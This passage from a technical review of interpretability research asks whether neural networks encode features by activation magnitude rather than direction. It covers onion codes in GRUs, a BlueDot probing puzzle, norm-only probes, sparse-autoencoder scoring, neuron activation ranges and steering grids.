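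The onion edit is less able to do the network's computation for it. It adds a vector that depends only on the old token, the new token and the position, so it can't compute anything from the rest of the sequence. The network's own decoder has to produce the whole output. When the edit succeeds, the network outputs a token it never read, so its state can be wrong in the sense the criterion requires. But the researcher supplies the old token's identity, so the edit doesn't show that the network identifies that token in the same way.

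The evidence that the decoder peels is less direct. Csordás and colleagues infer it from the gates, from probes with and without feedback, and from separately trained networks that received no feedback. A direct test, which they do not report, would feed a network the wrong token while it repeats a sequence. If the toy onion model holds a, b, c and receives b after outputting a, it wrongly repeats a. A network that reads each position from its own channels and ignores feedback would continue with b and c.

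### Do the tests assume what they are meant to show?

A sceptic can object that each of these tests reintroduces an assumption about how networks encode information. Fixing a format makes the assumption explicit, and penalizing complexity requires a view of which maps are simple. Testing on new inputs requires deciding which inputs count as the same task, and testing edited states requires choosing how to measure their distance from real ones. The untrained control seems to assume the least, but it still depends on the researcher's choice of method and score.

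Sutter and colleagues accept this, since they conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without assumptions about encoding. Geiger, Harding and Icard largely accept it too. They say that explaining unobserved behaviour requires knowing how a system works and learns, and that the right restrictions on maps may vary by task and between brains and artificial networks. Unlike the sceptic, they don't think this makes the minimal notion of implementation useless.

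Every test rests on assumptions, but some assumptions lead to predictions that can fail. An unrestricted map can fit any result, whereas the onion edit assumes one vector per token and a simple formula for the scales. It could have failed on the small GRUs, and it did fail more than half the time on networks of the same size trained without feedback. The result at size 64 is therefore evidence for a magnitude code, although a much stronger test would use a single shared scale and new combinations of token and position.

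## 2026: two independent features on one axis

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, based its *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* (2026) on a network whose makers knew that one feature was not linear. The puzzle therefore had a known answer, which Csordás and colleagues lacked when they worked out what code their GRUs used. BlueDot asked the public to find the feature and describe its geometry, and about 150 people submitted correct solutions.

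A pretrained sentence encoder turns each short text into 384 numbers, and a five-layer network uses them to make eight yes-or-no predictions, such as whether the text mentions a food, a country or a person, or whether it is a question. Each prediction is right more than 95% of the time. The puzzle concerns the 64 activations of one hidden layer, measured after a ReLU.

### Finding the feature

One solver trained two probes for each feature, a linear one and one with a hidden layer, and compared their AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen text with the feature gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text without it, with ties counting as half. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1 and random scores have 0.5. Below 0.5 the scores run the wrong way, and reversing them turns 0.21 into 0.79. AUC needs no threshold and does not depend on how common the feature is. (If only 10% of texts mention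 a country, a probe that always answers "no" is 90% accurate, but its AUC is 0.5.)

For seven features, both probes had an AUC of at least 0.995. For "country", the linear probe had 0.487 and the nonlinear one 0.987.

Othello-GPT had shown a similar gap because "black" combined two features that the network stored separately, so the solver checked whether "country" was a combination of two other labels. For each of the 21 pairs of other features, the solver compared "country" with three combinations: both features present, at least one, and exactly one. The best of these 63 candidates agreed with "country" on 51.2% of texts, no better than guessing. This rules out the simplest repeat of the Othello case, but "country" could still be a combination that includes an unlabelled feature.

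In a plot of the activations along the directions in which they varied most, the country texts were closer to the centre than the others. The solver tried two simple ways to use this. One was to assign each text to the class with the nearer average, which gave 49.5% accuracy. The solver concluded that the country texts had no common centre, but this does not follow from the result. Comparing the distances to two averages draws a flat boundary halfway between them, so the method is another linear classifier, and it fails whenever the two classes have the same centre.

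The norm worked better. Country texts had shorter activation vectors, and ranking texts by vector length, shortest first, gave an AUC of 0.79. But the norm combines all 64 activations, so variation from the other seven features obscures variation along the relevant direction.

### Reading a shape from a quadratic probe

The solver next fitted a quadratic probe, which computes the score

$$s(x) = x^\top A x + w^\top x + b$$

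The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, their squares and their pairwise products. Logistic regression can fit the weights as usual, because the squares and products are extra inputs. The probe had an AUC of 0.973 using only the eight directions with the most variation. Two directions gave 0.86, and about twelve gave 0.99.

A quadratic probe is easier to interpret than a small neural network because its matrix $A$ describes a shape. Any symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular axes $q_i$, its eigenvectors, each with a number $\lambda_i$, its eigenvalue, such that

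$$x^\top A x = \sum_i \lambda_i (q_i^\top x)^2$$

The quadratic part of the score is therefore a sum of squared projections. As the activation moves away from the centre in either direction along an axis, the score falls if the axis has a negative eigenvalue and rises if it has a positive one.

Suppose a feature is present when the sum of two activations, $x_1 + x_2$, is near zero. A suitable score is $-(x_1 + x_2)^2 = -x_1^2 - 2x_1x_2 - x_2^2$. Its matrix has eigenvalue −2 along the direction (0.71, 0.71) and 0 along (0.71, −0.71). The score therefore depends only on the first direction, and the inputs with the feature lie in a strip around the line $x_1 + x_2 = 0$. If both eigenvalues were negative, these inputs would lie inside an ellipse. If the eigenvalues had opposite signs, the score would be saddle-shaped.

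For "country", the eight eigenvalues were −8.47, −2.58, −0.93, −0.83, −0.52, −0.46, −0.07 and 0.70. The first is more than three times the next in magnitude, which suggests a strip with one main axis. But a large eigenvalue contributes little if the activations hardly vary along its axis, so the solver checked by using the main axis alone and got an AUC of 0.944.

This axis was close to the linear probe's direction for "food", with a cosine of 0.87 between them. No other feature's direction had a cosine above 0.39 with the axis. The solver then replaced the fitted axis with the food direction and squared the projection onto it. That one number predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976, as well as the eight-direction quadratic probe did.

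So a text's position on the food axis encodes two features. The sign shows whether the text mentions a food, and the distance from zero shows whether it mentions a country, with country texts near zero. The two features are independent in the data, since each of their four combinations occurs in 365 to 386 of the 1,500 texts. This is the same as the one-axis example, except that "yes" and "no" are swapped for the second feature.

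Full quadratic probes take a lot of compute in language models because the number of products grows with the square of the number of activations. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a full quadratic probe for Pythia-70m, which has 512 activations per layer, needed 131,841 coefficients and 44 minutes of training, compared with 513 coefficients and 38 seconds for a linear probe. At 768 activations, the full quadratic probe exceeded the computing budget.

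A "diagonal" version, which uses the squares but leaves out the products, takes less computation. It would read only part of a code like the puzzle's, because squaring a projection that involves several activations also produces products, such as $x_1x_2$ in the example. Another option is to keep only the directions with the most variation, as the puzzle's solver did, but this loses any feature stored along a direction with little variation.

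*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* tested its probes on whether a word is singular or plural, a feature that is nearly linear. On Pythia-70m, the linear probe's balanced accuracy was 0.919 and the diagonal probe's was 0.920. The comparison therefore shows the overhead of quadratic probes, but not whether they would find nonlinear features in a language model.

### Two orders on a line

When two yes-or-no features share an axis, the order of their combinations determines whether a linear probe can recover some information about the second feature or none. The table places the four combinations of "food" and "country" at −3, −1, 1 and 3.

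| Position | Additive order | Mirrored order |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | neither | neither |
| −1 | country only | country only |
| 1 | food only | food and country |
| 3 | food and country | food only |

In the additive order, mentioning a country always moves a text two steps to the right. In the mirrored order, it always moves the text towards zero, to the right if the text mentions no food and to the left if it does. In both orders, a threshold at zero perfectly separates texts that mention a food from those that don't.

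We find the AUC for "country" by comparing each position that has the feature with each that lacks it. In the additive order, the country positions are −1 and 3, and the others are −3 and 1. The country position is higher in three of the four comparisons (−1 is above −3, and 3 is above both), so the AUC is 0.75. In the mirrored order, the country positions are −1 and 1, and the others are −3 and 3. Each country position is above −3 and below 3, so the AUC is 0.5.

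The 0.487 in the puzzle fits the mirrored order. An additive code would have given 0.75. A researcher could have seen from this that some information about "country" was present, but might have mistaken it for a very noisy linear feature.

A quadratic probe can read the mirrored order, since a score that peaks at zero separates the inner positions from the outer ones. It cannot read the additive order, because the answer changes three times along the line and a quadratic score can cross a threshold only twice. The cubic score $p^3 - 4p$, where $p$ is the position, works because it is positive at −1 and 3 and negative at −3 and 1. The interleaved encoding that Elhage and colleagues described is an additive code, so a quadratic probe that finds nothing does not rule out packed values.

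### Distance from zero or exclusive-or

Another solver described "country" as an exclusive-or with "food". The other input is whether the text lies at the right-hand position of its food group. In the mirrored order, "country" is true when exactly one of "food" and "right-hand position" is true. This is consistent with the 63 failed combinations because "right-hand position" is not a labelled feature.

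To undo the exclusive-or, this solver found the direction that separates country texts from the rest within both the food and non-food groups, projected the activations onto it, and multiplied the projections by 1 for food texts and −1 for the others. This raised a linear probe's accuracy from 43% to 93%.

On the line, this is the same as measuring distance from zero. The sign of $p$ is positive exactly when the text mentions a food, so multiplying $p$ by the food sign gives

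$$p \times \text{sign}(p) = |p|$$

Squaring the projection, as the first solver did, ranks the texts in the same order.

The exclusive-or description also shows how close the puzzle comes to the Othello case. Let $f$ be 1 for texts that mention a food and −1 for the rest, and let $c$ do the same for "country". The mirrored order is then

$$p = f(2 - c) = 2f - fc$$

The product $fc$ is −1 when the text mentions exactly one of food and country. So the axis holds the sum of two features, "food" and "exactly one of food and country". If the network also stores $f$ on another direction, a linear probe can use that direction to cancel $2f$ and read the second feature perfectly. A linear probe for "country" still fails.

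The puzzle network probably stores "food" elsewhere too, because its food predictions hardly got worse when a solver removed the part of the activations that holds "country". A linear probe for "exactly one of food and country" might therefore succeed, which would be easy to test. Even if it did, the new label would have no plain meaning, unlike "mine" and "yours" in Othello, and the network's next layer still computes "country" from distance.

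### A centre in a plane

A third solver found that the code uses two dimensions by training a probe that first had to compress the 64 activations into a few numbers. With one number, the probe predicted "country" with 94.7% accuracy, and with two it reached 97.3%, about the same as a probe on all 64 activations. In the plane these two numbers define, country texts lie near a centre and the others lie farther out. The direction from the centre predicts whether the text mentions a food (98.3% accuracy) and its sentiment (98.0%), but it predicts "country" no better than chance.

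This arrangement looks like a strip from the side, so the descriptions are compatible. The eigenvalues also suggest an ellipse, since keeping only the two largest, −8.47 and −2.58, gives one about 1.8 times as long as it is wide. One axis is enough to read "country" well, but the plane describes more fully what the network uses.

The best evidence for that comes from the network's country output. The solver computed how this output responds to small changes in each of the 64 activations, which requires neither a probe nor labels. Two dimensions accounted for 97.3% of the variation in these responses across texts. The plane they span overlapped with the probe's plane by 0.757, on a scale where identical planes score 1 and random planes score about 0.18.

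### Editing the distance

The solver who described the exclusive-or tested the code causally with distributed alignment search, the method Csordás and colleagues used to look for position subspaces. The solver isolated one nonlinear coordinate, and copying its value from one run into another flipped the network's output.

The four positions show why the coordinate has to be nonlinear. Suppose the base text mentions only a food ($p = 3$) and the source text mentions only a country ($p = -1$). Copying $p$ would turn on "country" but also turn off "food". Copying only the distance from zero and keeping the base text's sign gives $p = 1$, which represents both features. Distance from zero is also a fixed, simple function, so it can't be adjusted to fit any algorithm, as an unrestricted map can.

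The solver who found the plane moved texts towards or away from the centre and left everything else unchanged. Inward moves changed the prediction to "country" for 82.1% of texts without a country, and outward moves removed that prediction for 99.2% of country texts. The other seven predictions changed in about 1% of cases. Giving every text the same average position in the plane reduced country accuracy to 50.1% but lowered accuracy on the other features by at most about two percentage points, so the network has no other usable copy of "country" at this layer.

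### How the linear copy disappears

A linear probe reads "country" with 99% accuracy one layer before the puzzle's layer, 43% at the puzzle's layer, and 96% one layer later. The solver who measured this described the network as folding the feature into an exclusive-or and then unfolding it.

The solver who studied the plane compared the same layer before and after its ReLU. Before the ReLU, the layer encodes "country" both linearly and by magnitude, and the ReLU removes only the linear code. 53 of the 64 neurons are negative for nearly every text before the ReLU, which then sets them to zero. A linear probe on these 53 neurons before the ReLU reads "country" with 98.1% accuracy, while one on the other 11 scores 47.6%. Distance from the centre predicts "country" with 93.1% accuracy before the ReLU and 94.8% after it.

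The next layer makes the feature linear again. Each of its 16 most important neurons for "country" responds to texts on one side of a line across the plane, and responds more strongly to texts farther from the line. The neurons' responses increase outwards from the centre in different directions, so their sum roughly measures a text's distance from the centre.

This network is not evidence that training tends to produce such codes. The solver who found the food axis suggested that a network packs features this way when it runs short of free directions. But this layer has 64 activations for eight features, and even the 11 neurons that usually stay active outnumber the features.

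A control experiment in *Can we teach a model to encode a semantic feature on a …*, by another entrant, is also evidence that a shortage of room does not explain the nonlinear encoding. A network of similar design was trained only to predict the eight labels, with three activations in the layer confined to a sphere. In that network, a linear probe for "country" had an AUC of 0.9996. BlueDot's description of the puzzle leaves out how the original network was trained, but the nonlinearity was deliberate, and the solver who studied the plane suspected training against a linear probe at that layer. Details such as the use of "food" as the shared axis may have arisen during training rather than by design.

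The puzzle does show that standard tools can find a magnitude code and that interventions can confirm it. But the solvers had help that an auditor would usually lack. BlueDot told them which layer to examine and that exactly one of eight named features was nonlinear.

### Scores that cancel

Another small network from 2026 learned to use distance from zero without anyone planning it. Two researchers trained it to recognise the names of eight famous athletes. Given a first and last name, it has to answer "famous" for Babe Ruth or Peyton Manning but not for Peyton Ruth.

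The researchers first designed a solution by hand. In it, each of six neurons responds to four of the athletes, and each athlete activates three neurons. A wrong combination activates at most two, so a threshold between two and three separates the athletes from the wrong combinations. When the researchers trained a network with six neurons, some worked this way, while the others formed pairs that used a different method.

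In that method, each first name has a score and the matching last name has the opposite score. The table shows the sums for three athletes whose first names have scores of 1, 2 and 3.

| | Ruth (−1) | Manning (−2) | Jordan (−3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babe (1) | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Peyton (2) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Michael (3) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The sum is zero for famous names and nonzero for all other combinations. One neuron computes ReLU of the sum and the other computes ReLU of its negative, and both count against "famous". Together they measure how far the sum is from zero.

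No linear readout of the sum can do this, because every wrong combination, such as Peyton Ruth with a sum of 1, has a reversed one, Babe Manning, with a sum of −1. If all combinations are equally common, the AUC is exactly 0.5 whatever the scores are. But the magnitude code exists only before the ReLU. After the ReLU, adding the two neurons' outputs and applying a threshold gives the answer, so a linear probe on those outputs would find it.

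The researchers also built a network by hand that uses only this method. Its two neurons can handle any number of names, as long as no two athletes share a first or last name. In practice, precision limits the number of names, as it does for the stack codes. If the scores are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, the smallest wrong sum is 0.29 for eight athletes but only 0.002 for a thousand.

Training a two-neuron network to find this solution was harder. It worked reliably when the researchers started the scores at negative values and used leaky ReLUs, which let a small part of a negative input through. Otherwise training needed help, such as noise from small batches, to avoid getting stuck. The trained network was fairly stable. Randomly changing its weights by about 10% reduced its accuracy, but further training restored it.

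The researchers chose the task and the tiny network, and in the two-neuron case they also chose a helpful starting point, but training found the opposite scores. The task suits this code because the network only has to decide whether a name is famous. All the famous names have a sum of zero, so a later layer could not use the sum to identify the athlete.

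## Vector length and activation strength in language models

The small networks in the BlueDot puzzle and the athlete task store a feature by magnitude. A language model could use the norm (length) of the whole activation vector, or the activation's strength along one direction. It could use strength along one direction without using the norm, so evidence about one is not enough to tell whether the model uses the other.

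### Probes that receive only the length

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested whether the norm of an activation vector, its length, carries information about a concept. They used seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets, two on sentiment, one on truthfulness and one on toxicity. For each model and dataset, they trained three linear probes: one on the raw activation vector, one on the same vector rescaled to length one, and one on the norm alone. The table gives each probe's accuracy, averaged over the seven models.

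| Dataset | Concept | Raw vector | Length one | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | truthfulness | 73.6% | 73.7% | 54.0% |
| CivilComments | toxicity | 79.0% | 78.9% | 51.3% |
| SST-2 | sentiment | 88.1% | 88.1% | 50.3% |
| IMDB | sentiment | 84.9% | 84.8% | 52.2% |

Rescaling changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. The norm-only probes scored between 45% and 58%, close to chance.

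Lack of variation, which would limit how much information the norm could carry, doesn't explain the norm-only probes' low scores. At the layer where Aparin and Gaintseva steered the models, the standard deviation of the norm at the last prompt token was 6–9% of its mean in the Llama and Qwen models. It was 53% in Gemma, where norm-only probes still scored only 47–52%.

The experiment's linear probe on the norm would miss a concept that is present at medium lengths and absent at short and long ones, as with feature B in the one-axis example. The datasets also cover only broad properties of a text, most of which a linear probe can detect well. They do not test for information about order or position, which the onion code stores.

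An onion code would produce the same pattern of scores. Rescaling the state $a + 0.4b + 0.16c$ to length one gives about $0.92a + 0.37b + 0.15c$, which keeps the proportions and therefore the order. A probe for "b comes first" would be perfect on both the raw and the rescaled vectors. A norm-only probe would be at chance, because all six orderings of a, b and c have the same norm, 1.09. The study is therefore good evidence that overall length does not carry these concepts, but it does not test whether strengths along individual directions do.

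### What the length does affect

The norm of an activation vector carries some information. In the Llama and Qwen models, the first token of a prompt often has a far larger norm than the rest, so the norm alone can identify it.

Vector length also affects how well a model writes after steering. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activation vectors towards a concept's direction and varied their length separately. With the strongest rotation and the original length, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose to 152 times its normal value. Making the rotated vectors 20% longer reduced this to 84 times. Scores on the concept tasks varied by at most 2.5 percentage points across the four lengths they tried.

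They suggest that a longer vector leaves more room for information other than the concept. Another possible explanation is that a longer vector changes direction less when a block adds its output to the running vector, because the block does so without first rescaling that vector. Adding (0, 5) turns the vector (10, 0) by 27 degrees, but turns (12, 0) by only 23. Length can therefore influence later computation even though no block reads it directly.

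Direction matters far more than length. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, swapped either the directions or the lengths of the vectors for random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's output distribution 219 times as much as swapping lengths. Part of that difference may come from the size of the edits, because two tokens' vectors are often similar in length but rarely in direction.

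### Dictionary features that follow the norm

Transformer blocks take normalised vectors as input, but a standard sparse autoencoder takes the residual stream vector before normalisation. Its score for each feature is the length of that vector times the length of the feature's encoder weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them. A long vector can therefore score higher than a short one that is better aligned with the feature. If the weight vector has length 1, a vector of length 500 with cosine 0.2 scores 100, while one of length 100 with cosine 0.8 scores 80.

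This matters most when features compete. Naihin and Stambler used BatchTopK, a method that keeps only the highest scores across a batch of tokens, on average 80 per token. They compared the standard score with

$$s_i(x) = e^{b}\,\lVert x \rVert^{a} \cos(x, w_i) + b_i$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's encoder direction and training chooses $a$. (They first subtract a fixed offset from $x$.) At $a = 1$ the score is the usual weighted sum, up to a constant factor, and at $a = 0$ it ignores length. Training started at $a = 0$ and was free to move towards 1. A single value shared by all features settled at 0.26. When each feature had its own value, the mean was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

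Both kinds of dictionary were trained on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, with 65,536 features each. A feature in one dictionary matched a feature in the other if the two were active on nearly the same tokens and had similar decoder directions. Of the standard dictionary's 64,450 live features, 55,789 had no match. These unmatched features had 86% of their activations on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms. The share would be about 25% if their activation did not depend on the norm.

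Naihin and Stambler conclude that the standard dictionary spends most of its capacity on detecting length. The count of 55,789 doesn't quite establish this, because it comes from the matching test, and the 86% describes the unmatched features as a group. The cosine dictionary also had about 55,000 unmatched features, but their activations were spread more evenly over short and long vectors. A language model judged about a fifth of the features in each dictionary to be interpretable. Naihin and Stambler acknowledge that the standard features may encode something that only correlates with length.

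Single features did match known concepts better in the cosine dictionary than in the standard one. The researchers classified examples in eight datasets using only the feature that best predicted each dataset's labels. Accuracy averaged 66.7% with the standard dictionary and 81.3% with the cosine version, at almost identical reconstruction quality. When they restricted both dictionaries to features that had a match in the other, the gap shrank to two percentage points, so most of the gain came from features that the standard dictionary had not learned.

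Removing features was also more selective with the cosine dictionary. As the researchers removed more of the features that best predicted a concept, the ratio of intended effects to side effects rose from 8.4 to 21.8 with the cosine dictionary but fell from 5.6 to 1.4 with the standard one.

One exception was sentiment, where the standard dictionary did 3.5 points better. Naihin and Stambler take this as a sign that magnitude carries information about sentiment. Aparin and Gaintseva's norm-only probes give this little support, since they scored near chance on both sentiment datasets, though in other models.

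The cosine score also lost its advantage in the deep layers of three models that use LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm. Naihin and Stambler suggest that LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean lets some information about magnitude through. But LayerNorm, like RMSNorm, discards overall length, so that information cannot include the length itself.

These results reflect the tool more than the model. The encoder's score can by itself produce features that respond to long vectors, so a dictionary full of such features is not evidence that the model stores concepts by length.

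### Neurons with different ranges for different concepts

Activation strength along a single axis is simplest to examine in a single neuron. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) divides a neuron's activations into eight equal ranges and counts which classes of input fall in each. Neuron 136 in one image network responds to dogs at lower activations and to snow at its highest. Existing methods that explained the neuron from its top activations missed its response to dogs.

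In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) looked for similar ranges in language models. They treated each entry of the hidden state as a neuron and recorded its values for texts of each class, such as news about sport or business. The values for one class usually formed a bell curve, so they defined the class's range as the mean of those values plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations.

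To test whether the ranges matter, they tried to make a model forget one class while keeping the others. They set the most active neurons for that class to zero, either on every input or only when a neuron's value fell within the class's range. The table gives results for DBPedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes. "Little overlap" is the share of comparisons between two classes in which their activation distributions overlapped by less than 25%. The other columns give the change in accuracy in percentage points.

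| Model | Little overlap | Target class, whole neurons | Other classes, whole neurons | Target class, ranges | Other classes, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.9% | −2.8 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 | 66.7% | −81.0 | −15.4 | −78.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.8% | −99.2 | −91.2 | −98.6 | −66.3 |

In GPT-2, zeroing only the range removed the target class almost as well as zeroing whole neurons and did about a tenth of the damage to other classes. In Llama, it still destroyed most of the model's ability on the other classes, but it did much less harm to general text prediction. It raised perplexity from 7.0 to 7.9, while zeroing whole neurons raised it to 12.2.

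Haider and colleagues' description of the overlap between concepts as minimal fits BERT much better than Llama. On a dataset of six emotions, only 4.4% of the comparisons in Llama had little overlap, and 41.7% had an overlap above 75%. BERT and GPT-2 had been fine-tuned on the classification tasks, which may have pushed the classes apart.

Separate ranges on a neuron are not evidence of a magnitude code. Suppose sport adds the vector (3, 1) to the activations of two neurons and business adds (1, 3). The concepts have different ranges on the first neuron, where sport adds 3 and business adds 1. But they also have different directions, so a linear probe that subtracts one neuron's activation from the other's separates them easily. A neuron is one coordinate of the activation vector, and almost any linear code will produce different average values on it for different concepts. Evidence for a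 magnitude code would have to show that the concepts share a direction and that no other direction distinguishes them.

The same method helped with sparse-autoencoder features, which are meant to have one meaning each. With a dictionary of about 65,000 features, zeroing whole features for a DBPedia class lowered accuracy on the other classes by 17.5 points and raised perplexity by 6.2. Zeroing them only within the class's range reduced the accuracy drop to 9.8 points and the perplexity increase to 0.3. The features were evidently also active outside those ranges, where the model used them for other text.

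*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives a clearer case of one unit with several meanings. It studies models trained with most of their weights at zero. In a circuit that counts brackets, one node takes one value outside any list, another inside a list, and a third inside a nested list. If the values rise with depth, one threshold can detect "inside a list", but no single threshold can detect "exactly one level deep", because that value lies between the other two.

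Even so, the bracket node fits the linear representation hypothesis if we call nesting depth the feature and the node's value its intensity. As the paper concludes for sparse autoencoders, explaining a feature means explaining why it is as active as it is, or arguing that the degree of activation doesn't matter.

### Labels taken from the strongest examples

Researchers usually label a dictionary feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, point out that many features make sense only when they are strongly active. For example, one feature in SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, responds to documentation inside Python code in the top 70% of its activation range, but to a wide variety of text at lower strengths.

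The weak activations might carry a second meaning, or they might be interference from other features that point in similar directions. Quirke and colleagues tried to remove the problem by forcing every activation strength to be 0 or 1. On average, the resulting binary features were easier to interpret than ordinary ones, but replacing the model's activations with the dictionary's output harmed the model's predictions more. Some binary features were active on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, whereas no ordinary feature was active on more than 10%. When the researchers weighted features by how often they were active, the binary ones were often less interpretable. The researchers suspect that the information from weak activations had moved into the very frequent features.

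A feature's label can also fail to predict what happens when a researcher changes the feature's strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) labelled features from the examples that activated them most strongly. They then added each feature's direction to the activations, multiplied by a range of positive and negative coefficients.

The clearest case is a feature in Gemma-2-2B-it. It activates most strongly on passages in which the model says that it is only an AI and compares itself with humans. Without steering, 97% of answers to introspective questions contained such a disclaimer, and 6% used a collective "we". At a steering coefficient of −200, 61% contained a disclaimer and all used "we". The text remained about as varied as normal, so the model's output had not broken down, but it became repetitive at −400 and +400.

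The table compares two features in Qwen3-1.7B. The first row gives the share of answers with an AI disclaimer, and the second row gives the share with philosophical vocabulary.

| Feature label | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI self-disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Humans creating art | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |

The second feature behaves roughly as a single concept should, because adding more of the direction produces more of the effect. The first does not, because disclaimers become rarer on both sides of a peak. At +500, the model instead talks about being "deep in contemplation and introspection". But only 12 of 96 answers at that setting were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering, so the introspective answers are partly a result of steering damaging the model's output. Another feature showed a similar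 rise and fall, but 89% of its outputs at the far end were word loops or nonsense.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes only one range of activation, not the whole axis. Their evidence supports this for steering but is weaker for what the model stores when it reads ordinary text. A sparse autoencoder's activations are never negative, so the "we" voice at −200 does not correspond to a weak natural activation. It may just be how Gemma answers when something suppresses its usual disclaimer. Comparing ordinary texts where the feature is weakly active with ones where it is strongly active, as Quirke and colleagues did, would test the natural range more directly.

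It is also unclear how common such switches are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 features in Qwen with a rule they fixed in advance. The rule flagged one candidate, which they rejected after reading the outputs, and it missed the disclaimer feature. They attribute finding no further cases to Qwen's text becoming repetitive at the coefficients that change its style. They do not estimate how often labels are incomplete.

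### What a dictionary would do with an onion code

The onion code is a case where strength definitely changes the meaning, so it shows what a dictionary could miss. The following is an inference from the toy model, not an experimental result. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has learned one entry for each token, with perpendicular directions of length one. Its strengths for three sequences would be:

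| Sequence | Strength of a | Strength of b | Strength of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| b, a, c | 0.4 | 1 | 0.16 |
| c, b, a | 0.16 | 0.4 | 1 |

The dictionary rebuilds all three states exactly, but the same three entries are active each time, so only their strengths reveal the order.

Labeling b's entry from its strongest examples would lose the information about b's position. With four possible tokens, there are 64 sequences of length three, and 37 of them contain b. The 16 that activate the entry most strongly all begin with b. A researcher who read only those 16 might label the entry "the sequence begins with b", which is wrong for the other 21. The label "the sequence contains b" is right for all 37 but leaves out b's position.

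Training for sparsity would also tend to remove the last tokens before the earlier ones. A common penalty adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the strengths to the squared error, which lowers the best value of each strength by $\lambda/2$, to a minimum of zero. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the strengths 1, 0.4 and 0.16 become 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so c disappears. A dictionary that keeps only the two largest strengths would also lose c. This would be easy to overlook, because c accounts for only 2% of the state's squared length.

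In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) explain why an entry for "b in second place" is hard to learn. In a sparse autoencoder with ReLU or JumpReLU (a version with a minimum strength), each entry is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate only concepts that a linear probe could separate. They name onion features among the concepts that may not be linearly separable. In the toy model, a linear probe can separate "contains b" but not "b in second place".

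TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest entries for each token, separate concepts by angle instead and could reveal part of the token order. If no token repeats, keeping one entry would identify the first token, and keeping two would identify the first two. Comparing dictionaries that keep one, two and three entries would then recover the whole sequence.

A larger dictionary might also reveal the order by learning combinations. An entry for "a, then b" could point along $a + 0.4b$ and would rebuild that part of the state with a strength of 1.08. Separate entries for a and b need a total of 1.4, so a penalty on total strength would favour the combined entry. But with 30 tokens, the first two positions alone have 870 ordered pairs, even without repeats.

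Binary strengths are another option if the decoder's vectors can have different lengths. In a sequence of three different tokens, b could have three entries that become active when its coefficient passes 0.08, 0.28 and 0.7, with decoder vectors $0.16b$, $0.24b$ and $0.6b$. One active entry would mean that b is third, two that it is second, and three that it is first. The vectors of the active entries would add up to b times its correct coefficient. Repeated tokens would require more thresholds, because each combination of positions has its own coefficient.

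## Whether large transformers have reason to store information nonlinearly

A dictionary's losses on an onion code matter in practice only if large language models use such codes. Csordás and colleagues believed that transformers could learn them but ran no experiments on transformers. The evidence so far consists of arguments about what a transformer needs, and of measurements that researchers mostly made for other reasons.

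### Limited width

The main argument for expecting nonlinear codes, made by Csordás and colleagues, is that a large language model handles an enormous number of features with a fairly small running vector (the residual stream), so it may face the same pressure to compress as a small GRU. For example, in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined a dictionary of about 131,000 directions for Gemma 2 9B, whose residual stream has 3,584 entries.

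But those 131,000 entries are directions, and crowding of this kind is superposition, which is still a linear code. Superposition can store many features if they are rarely active. Suppose a network stores two such features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, in one number, $x_1 - x_2$. ReLU of that number recovers $x_1$ and ReLU of its negative recovers $x_2$, except when both are active. The best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this contrast to show how much recovery depends on the readout method. A shortage of dimensions can therefore make linear readout poor even without a magnitude code.

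Width matters even less if the readout only has to pick out the strongest feature. Two researchers trained a linear network to pass 100 features through two dimensions, and scored it on only one target feature per example. Other features interfered weakly with almost every training example. When the features were then tested one at a time, the network gave the highest output to the right one for 31 of the 100. When trained without interference, it did so for more than 50. The task was easy because the scoring didn't penalize false readings of absent features. Those errors do affect layers that compute with several features at once.

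### Feedback and attention

Language models receive each token they write as their next input, and this feedback made the onion code practical in GRUs. A GRU overwrites its only state, so a token it subtracts is removed for all later steps. But a transformer computes a new vector for each token and never changes the vectors at earlier positions. To decode an onion code, it would have to copy the packed vector to the new position and subtract the tokens it has already written.

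Attention usually makes nonlinear storage unnecessary. An attention head takes a weighted average of linearly transformed vectors from earlier positions. A transformer that has to repeat a list can therefore fetch each item from the position where it appeared. Its memory grows with the text, so it doesn't have to fit the whole list into one vector.

Attention could still write an onion code in a single step. Suppose a head gives the tokens a, b and c scores that fall by 0.92 from one token to the next. After softmax, the head writes $0.64a + 0.26b + 0.10c$, the same state that the gradually closing gates produced in the GRU example. The output layer could read the outermost token, since it too picks the highest score. A transformer therefore has the components needed for an onion code, but it has little use for one while it can still attend to the original tokens.

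### Normalisation keeps relative sizes

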